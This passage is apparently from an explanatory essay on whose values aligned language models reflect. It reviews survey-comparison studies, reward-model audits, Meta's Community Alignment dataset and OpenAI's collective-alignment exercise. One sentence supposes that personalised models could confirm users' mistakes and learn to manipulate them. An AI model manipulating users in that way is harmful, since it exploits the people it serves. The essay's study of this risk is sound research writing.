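The best objection is that a few people then decide for everyone else, and competition between companies doesn't necessarily fix this. Chalkidis traces the targets of all six families of models to the same three goals of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Researchers at Anthropic proposed these in 2021, partly because they were "simple and memorable". The objection is weaker for rules against helping someone build a weapon than for advice on marriage or religion, where an American company has no obvious claim to know best.

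Others want the target to represent the groups that a model affects. Members of a group can often foresee harms that outsiders miss, and people may have more reason to accept a decision they helped make. But representation doesn't guarantee influence. In a random sample of 1,000 people from around the world, about 20 would be native speakers of Punjabi. If a model were trained on the whole sample's pooled preferences, the rest could outvote those 20 whenever they disagreed.

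A lab could give small groups extra weight, but it would then have to decide which groups deserve it and on which questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* concludes that no system can match everyone's preferences at once. It suggests training models that different groups could adapt, but warns that a model adapted to one group may still affect people outside it.

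Personalisation applies that idea to individuals. Gârbacea argues that a target based on pooled preferences fits an average user who may not exist. If 60% of people like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, a single model will disappoint one group, whereas a model that adapts to each user could please both. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15–30% over ordinary models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised tasks. However, a model that matches someone's habits more closely doesn't necessarily leave that person better off.

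The strongest objection to personalisation is that a model that gives people what they already like may confirm their mistakes, shield them from other views and learn how to manipulate them. Gârbacea proposes letting models adapt only within safety limits that apply to everyone. Somebody still has to set those limits, so personalisation reduces what a shared standard has to cover but doesn't remove the need for one.

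Personalisation could also favour the people whom AI already serves best. A model learns a user's preferences from past conversations, and an office worker who uses it all day has far more of them than a woman who borrows a phone to ask about her pregnancy. She gets the model's default responses until it has learned enough about her.

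## Experiments and surveys on whose preferences models follow

Researchers can study whose preferences a model follows without knowing who rated its answers. Many compare the model's answers with people's answers to opinion surveys. Others compare models before and after preference training, examine reward models, or ask people which responses they prefer.

### Comparisons with opinion surveys

The usual method comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023). It compared nine models' answers to 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans with the answers of different groups, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026). *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber et al., 2026) recounts that OpenAI's instruction-tuned models were closer to the groups that the company's annotators came from.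 This fits the idea that annotators pass on their views, but the same groups may also have written more of the text the models learned from.

Esin Durmus and colleagues compared Claude's answers to survey questions with public opinion in many countries and found them closest to Western views. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring Claude's answers closer to those of people who speak these languages.

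Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, repeated the comparison with newer models and more countries. They used 144 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks more than 1,000 people in each of 66 countries and regions about politics, religion and ethics. Eight models had to state what percentage of answers each option should get. For a question with n options in order, such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", the score is

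1 − W/(n − 1).

W is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps answers have to move along the scale to turn one set of percentages into the other. The researchers then average the scores over all questions. In this invented example, 40% of a country's people choose the first of four options, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth.

| Model's percentages | W | Score |
|---|---|---|
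| 30, 40, 20, 10 | 0.1 | 0.97 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | 1.0 | 0.67 |

The second model spreads its answers evenly, showing no preference, and still scores 0.83. A score in the 0.80s is therefore less impressive than it seems, and the differences between countries are more informative than the scores.

GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States, 0.895 for Chile, 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt. On a four-option question, the gap between the United States and Egypt means the model's answers are about a third of a step further from Egyptians' answers than from Americans'.

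Some countries score well because their people hold typical opinions. To allow for this, Liu and colleagues also measured how close each country was to the average of all countries. DeepSeek-R1 matched American opinion about as well as the world average did, and it matched some other rich countries better than the average did. Chile's high score was misleading, because the world average was even closer to Chilean opinion. The average was also closer than the model to opinion in most countries, including Egypt, Myanmar and Libya.

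### The language of the prompt

Unlike Durmus and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found that asking in a country's own language instead of English usually brought models' answers closer to local opinion. It did so in more than 82% of 240 combinations of model, country and type of prompt. The table shows average scores for the eight models.

| Prompt | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.812 | 0.841 |
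| Chinese or German | 0.837 | 0.861 |
| English, with an instruction to answer as someone from the country | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| Chinese or German, with the same instruction | 0.859 | 0.877 |

Changing the language helped about as much as telling the model which country to imitate, and doing both helped more. The improvements of 0.02 to 0.05 are small compared with DeepSeek-R1's gap of 0.11 between the United States and Egypt. The effect also varied by model, and GPT-5 did slightly worse for Germany when asked in German.

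The two studies may disagree because they measured answers differently. Durmus and colleagues used the probabilities the model gave to each option, whereas Liu and colleagues had the models write out percentages. Liu and colleagues also tested later models and more languages.

When a model writes out percentages, they may reflect its information about public opinion rather than how it would answer a user. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe earlier research in which models that could accurately describe a group's opinions often failed to reproduce them when answering as individual members. A chatbot could likewise describe what most Egyptians think about divorce and still give an Egyptian user advice based on American attitudes.

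A model can also match a population's answers to each question without representing its people well. Suppose half of a country supports one policy, the other half supports a second, and nobody supports both. A model that decided each simulated person's support for each policy by a separate coin flip would match both percentages, but a quarter of its simulated people would support both. Williams and colleagues tested for this problem by comparing how answers to 193 survey questions go together. Training a small model on text from particular groups brought its percentages closer to those groups' than instructing it to imitate them did. The instruction reproduced the connections between opinions slightly better, but neither method reproduced them well.

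### Models before and after preference training

A survey comparison of finished models can't separate the effect of preference data from the effect of the text the models learned from first. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) addressed this in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* by studying the effects of training models on preferences across English dialects, other languages, and opinions from and about different countries.

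Preference training created disparities between English dialects and between countries' opinions, but it also improved the models' abilities in several languages. Spillover and steering can therefore occur in the same training run. A Nigerian user might get a more capable assistant whose opinions are further from her own, and an ability benchmark would show only the improvement.

This design provides better evidence about training than a survey of finished models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the annotators' nationality. Preference training also depends on the choice of prompts, instructions and candidate answers, any of which could cause the disparities.

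### Opinions that reward models score highly

Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, examined reward models directly, which avoids the refusals and unusable answers that chatbots sometimes give to survey questions. Yang had seven publicly available reward models score each possible answer to 493 questions from the Pew surveys. Yang then converted the scores for each question into percentages, using the same kind of formula that turns rewards into predicted choices during training, and compared the percentages with the opinions of 60 groups of Americans.

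How well a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on which model was tested. On a second dataset, the best model scored 0.930 against all respondents and the worst 0.732. But the models tended to match the same groups better than others. The average rank correlation between models was 0.67 across all groups, 0.91 across income groups and 0.83 across political parties. It was only 0.30 across ethnic groups, so the models did not share a consistent ethnic bias.

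The reward models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education, and people with incomes below $30,000 also ranked well. Critics of Silicon Valley might not expect these groups to rank so high. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked badly.

Part of this pattern may come from the measure. A reward model that gives similar scores to every answer produces nearly even percentages, which look most like those of a group whose members disagree. In the example above, even percentages scored 0.83 against a divided country, but they would score only 0.60 against a group in which 85% choose the first option and 5% choose each of the others. People with strong political views may agree with each other more, so a reward model that scores all answers about the same would seem biased against them.

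The audit therefore gives good evidence that different reward models can share the same pattern, but weaker evidence that they favour poorer or less educated people. It also covers only American opinion on the Pew questions, and the seven models are older, public ones, so labs could be using reward models with quite different biases. Yang found no evidence that describing a target group in the prompt was enough to correct the biases.

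### The Community Alignment study

The largest of these studies, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), asked people to choose between chatbot responses, which is closer to how labs collect preference data. Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited samples that matched each country's population by age, gender, education, region and, in the United States, race.

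The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing. Each participant saw 20 of them in a local language, each with four possible responses. One was the normal response from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The researchers had selected and edited the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced.

The main analysis used two scales that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion, to secular-rational values, which emphasize reason and social change. For example, a grieving person might prefer a response that draws on religious faith or one that offers only secular comfort. The other scale runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as personal autonomy.

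Choices at the secular-rational or self-expression end scored 1, balanced choices 0.5, and choices at the other end 0. Each participant's average scores gave their position on the two scales. In every country, positions clustered around the middle, but many people were clearly in each of the four corners. People within each country therefore disagreed substantially, and a model could match an American as poorly as a Brazilian.

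Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 leading models and let them answer freely. A judge based on GPT-4o placed each answer on the scales relative to the balanced response. The judge's labels had matched the researchers' 80–91% of the time, depending on the language and scale. In English, almost all the models' average positions were in the corner for secular-rational and self-expression values. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

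The best-known result is that the models' English responses align with only 41% of human preferences. To get this figure, the researchers took the lowest model score on each scale and counted the people at or above both of those scores. If the lowest scores were 0.60 and 0.65, someone at 0.70 and 0.80 would count as matched, but someone at 0.55 and 0.80 would not.

The 41% is better read as a measure of how narrow the models' range is than as a satisfaction rate. The other 59% didn't necessarily dislike the models' answers, because someone just below a cutoff might be happy with them. Someone far above the cutoffs also counts as matched, even if every model is too moderate for them. The main analysis left out every case where someone chose the normal Llama response, which removed some of the best evidence that people liked what a current model already offered.

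That narrow range still matters to users. If all 21 models lean the same way, someone who wants more traditional answers can't get them just by switching to a competitor's model, although she could ask any of the models for them.

### Candidate responses and what models can learn

The narrow range also limits what a lab can learn from annotators. If all four responses to a grieving person are secular, a religious annotator can pick the kindest one but can't record that she would have preferred a prayer, and recruiting more annotators like her would not reveal that preference.

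Labs usually generate candidate responses by sampling from a model several times independently, with some randomness in the choice of words. Zhang and colleagues found that a set of four such responses included at least one traditional response only 15% of the time, on average, and at least one survival response 30% of the time. If every sample has the same chance p of being traditional, the chance of getting at least one in four is

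1 − (1 − p)⁴.

A result of 15% implies that p, the chance that a single sample gives a traditional response, is about 4%. At that rate, a lab would need about 23 samples to have a 60% chance of getting at least one traditional response. Making the choice of words more random did not reliably widen the range of values.

The researchers found that they could solve this with far fewer resources by asking one model for four responses at once and telling it that the responses should represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the figure for traditional responses from 15% to 60% and for survival responses from 30% to 53%. The prompt did not mention either kind of value, so the model could already write such responses but seldom did so by default.

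To test whether this affected training, they took prompts from an existing preference dataset and varied only the source of the candidate responses. GPT-4o acted as an annotator who always preferred one kind of value. They then trained two Llama models on its choices and measured how often the trained models' responses expressed that value more strongly than the original models' responses did.

| Source of the candidate responses | How often the trained model won |
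|---|---|
| One model, sampled independently | Close to 50%, or chance |
| 21 models, sampled independently | Close to 50%, or chance |
| One model, asked for diverse values | About 70–90% |

One model with a better prompt was therefore more useful than 21 models without it. The result is strong because it held for several training methods and for values at both ends of each scale. But the annotator was a program with a single, consistent preference, so the experiment did not have to pool choices from people who disagree.

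Zhang and colleagues used the new method to build a public dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About 66% of the comparisons are not in English. By contrast, Anthropic's early public dataset has 169,352 comparisons, all in English, from 115 annotators. In Community Alignment, at least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement instead of guessing at it from single ratings.

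The dataset still leaves out most of the world, including every African country and every low-income country, and Hindi is its only Indian language. Annotators earned $28–90 an hour, depending on education and country, so extending the approach to hundreds of languages would be expensive. Publishing the data also does not oblige Meta or anyone else to train a product on it.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

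OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) tested whether the public agrees with the company's written rules. The exercise involved about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan, with about a third in the United States. All had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language.

Participants, who had not read the Model Spec, each saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer might be a matter of opinion, and ranked four responses to each prompt. OpenAI generated three of the responses to represent different points of view and took the fourth from GPT-4o, so the responses varied more than ordinary samples would have. A version of GPT-5 then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty,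 humility, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of support for the rules than it seems. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5 on data about human preferences, so the model could have predicted what people like without relying much on the document. OpenAI acknowledges this. An average can also hide differences between countries. If Americans had agreed 90% of the time and everyone else 75%, the overall figure would still have been 80%.

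OpenAI used a reasoning model to draft changes based on the disagreements and test whether the new wording brought the rankings closer to the participants'. A researcher also read the responses and proposed changes. The researcher noticed that people would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this preference. Staff then decided which changes to adopt, and participants did not vote on the final wording.

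In one change, OpenAI clarified that the model may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or candidate. Many participants also wanted it to tailor political messages to particular people, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale manipulation. Many also supported erotica for consenting adults, but the company put that off until it had worked out safeguards. The Model Spec published that October still barred tailored political persuasion and restricted erotica (OpenAI, 2025).

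There are good reasons not to treat such a survey as a binding vote. Participants judged single conversations and had little reason to consider the effects of millions of people using the same feature. Someone might reasonably want help with a persuasive letter to a neighbour and still oppose a tool that sends different propaganda to every voter. But OpenAI alone decided when such concerns should override what participants wanted, so the exercise only let the public advise the company.

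In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon produce erotica for verified adults, as Fortune (2025) reported. The survey does not fully explain the announcement, because users and developers had been asking for a "grown-up mode" since 2024, before the survey. Commercial pressure may also have influenced the decision, since rivals such as xAI already offered sexually explicit chatbots.

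OpenAI later published the criteria behind participants' choices. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. Most of the prompts also have a short list of four popular, compatible criteria. In a follow-up with 982 people, participants preferred the response that scored better on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores predicted the group's combined ranking better, putting about 75% of pairs of responses in the right order.

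The short lists can drop a minority's concerns. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full set of criteria included both explaining the Islamic context and avoiding unrequested religious commentary. The short list included keeping a neutral tone and mentioning gender equality, but not explaining the Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short lists often reflect the dominant views among participants. Other researchers can still use the full dataset to find what the short lists omitted.

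### Opinions about the world and preferences about assistants

Opinion surveys may exaggerate how much people disagree about chatbots. A vegetarian and a beef farmer could both want a chatbot to present the arguments about eating meat without telling them what to do. In records that OpenAI published on Hugging Face, 14 participants ranked four responses to a question about whether people should stop eating beef. Thirteen gave first place to one of two responses that left the decision to the individual. Nobody gave first place to the response that told everyone to stop, and nine people called it unacceptable.

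This is only one prompt, but it shows why a model can serve a country's people well without reproducing their survey answers. Reproducing them exactly could even be harmful. If 30% of a population held a false belief about vaccines, few people would want a health assistant to repeat it in 30% of its answers.

The people in the Community Alignment survey also clustered around the middle of both scales, which suggests that balanced responses could satisfy many of them. An average position in the middle doesn't prove this, because someone who chose a religious response half the time and a secular one the other half would also average out there. But even if most people do prefer balance, the 21 models were off-centre.

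Agreement is probably wider in ordinary use than in any of these studies, because researchers picked prompts or responses to reveal different values. A Punjabi speaker and an American with the same dangerous symptom mostly need the same advice. Differences in values matter more when a family disagrees about who should decide on treatment, or when someone asks for comfort after a death.

### Pretraining text and annotators

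Models might also get their opinions mainly from pretraining, when they learn to predict text. If so, new annotators would change little. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) compared four small Qwen and Llama models with people who had rated offensive or violent posts. All four models diverged from the same demographic groups, including raters from sub-Saharan Africa. Lai and colleagues suspect the cause is bias in the text both model families learned from.

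The similarity is consistent with that explanation but can't confirm it, because developers had already trained all four models to follow instructions. The models could have acquired the same bias during that training, especially if developers used similar preference data or copied answers from the same older models.

Other evidence suggests that later training matters. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite research by David Rozado in which most chatbots leaned left on political tests, while models without the later training were comparatively neutral. But a model trained only to predict text may look neutral because it answers questionnaires almost at random. Ryan and colleagues provide more convincing evidence by comparing models before and after preference training, which widened the disparities in how closely the models matched different countries' opinions.

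Pretraining and later training probably both contribute. Pretraining gives a model the ability to write religious and secular responses, and later training can affect which it produces by default. When Zhang and colleagues added one sentence of instructions, the same model gave traditional responses much more often, so a lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle for those prompts. It could be a bigger obstacle for a small community whose customs hardly appear in the pretraining text.

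### Links to a lab's customers and research agenda

None of these studies directly tests whether a lab's research agenda or customer base determines its alignment target. They measure how closely models match various populations but don't record who pays the developer, which problems it works on, or whom it recently hired to rate answers.

In the nearest test, Czolgowski and Iyasele compared an American model (Gemma 3), a Polish one (Bielik) and a Chinese one (Qwen3) with survey answers from the three countries. They asked each model to answer as 63 types of people, defined by country, sex, age and education. No model did best for its own country. The largest mismatch for any combination of model and country was between Qwen3 and China, with a normalised distance of 0.436, where 0 is a perfect match.

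This counts against the idea that developers pass on their own country's opinions. But Qwen3 may just have been worse at imitating people because it was smaller, with 4 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) compared with 11 and 12 billion for the others. A developer's nationality also doesn't reliably indicate its market, since a Chinese company can build a model for programmers around the world. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the much larger DeepSeek-R1, which handled Chinese well but was not especially close to Chinese opinion.

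Czolgowski and Iyasele also showed that very little training can adjust a model's survey answers. They trained Bielik for less than 15 minutes on fewer than 1,200 examples for the five types of people it matched worst, which reduced the mismatch by 16.8%. Afterwards, the worst-matched people were elderly Chinese instead of Americans. A lab that corrected its model only for the customers who complained could likewise make it worse for people who had never used it.

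Comparing these scores with usage records would be a first step in testing whether customers influence the target. If they do, models should match opinion best in the countries where people use them most. But English text could explain the same pattern, and people may use a model more because it already suits them. Liu and colleagues also found surprisingly high scores for Slovakia and Mongolia, neither of which is a large market.

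An experiment could separate these causes. A lab could take one pretrained model, generate responses with diverse values, and have two groups rate them, one sampled from its paying customers and the other from the general population of the same countries, including people who don't use AI. The lab would train one model on each group's ratings and have new people from both groups compare the results without knowing which model was which. If customers preferred the model trained on customers' ratings and everyone else preferred the other, the customer base would matter even with the same pretraining text.

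Testing the influence of the research agenda would need a different comparison. A lab that concentrates on coding may collect many ratings from programmers, and their preference for short, direct answers could carry over to the model's answers about a difficult pregnancy. The lab could add coding ratings to the training data for one copy of a model and an equal number of ratings on everyday advice to the data for another, using annotators from the same population. Punjabi-speaking mothers could then judge both models' health answers, and clinicians could check them for accuracy.
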